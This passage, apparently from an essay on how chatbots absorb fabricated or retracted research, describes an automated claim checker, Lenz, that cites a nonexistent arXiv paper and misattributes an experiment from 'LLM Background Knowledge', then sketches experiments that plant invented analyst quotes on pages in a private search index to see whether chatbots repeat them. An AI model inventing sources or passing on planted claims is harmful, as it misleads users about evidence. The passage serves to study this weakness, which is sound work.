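The closest thing to such a test happened by accident. Lenz, the automated claim checker, assessed the statement that researchers had invented bixonimania and that AI systems had treated it as real. It correctly rated this "Mostly True", but its main evidence was an August 2024 paper on arXiv, a preprint server. A search of arXiv finds no such paper, and the real team had used a different server. Lenz also listed "LLM Background Knowledge" as a source, which credited the experiment to researchers "including Alex Taylor" instead of Osmanovic Thunström. Lenz's page doesn't show how the false reference arose.

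Toner-Rodgers's paper would suit a proper test because it came out in late 2024 and MIT disowned it in May 2025. A model with a training cut-off between those dates, such as Gemini 3, could have learned the paper's results but not that MIT had disowned the paper. With search on, the same model could find MIT's statement.

A tester could ask some questions that name the paper and some general ones, such as what evidence there is that AI speeds up the discovery of materials. The tester would then sort the answers into those that give the result as fact, give it with a warning, describe the research as unreliable, or don't mention it. Five chatbots, ten questions, ten repeats and two search settings would produce 1,000 answers, which a small team could score by hand. Similar questions about a sound study from the same months would show whether the chatbots were cautious about the disowned paper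 in particular or about all such research.

The KPMG report would need different questions, because it contained claims about named organisations. The tester could ask how UBS uses AI agents, without mentioning KPMG, and check whether the chatbot repeats the disputed account.

Neither case would show whether quoting an invented expert makes chatbots more likely to repeat a claim. To test that, someone would have to write pages making claims about, say, 40 obscure AI products, and randomly choose half of the pages to quote a made-up analyst. If chatbots repeated the claims attributed to an analyst more often, the attribution would be the likely reason. Putting these pages in a private search index would be safer than publishing them on the open web. Osmanovic Thunström consulted doctors and patients to keep her experiment harmless, but her invented disease still ended up in a study of 250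 real people.
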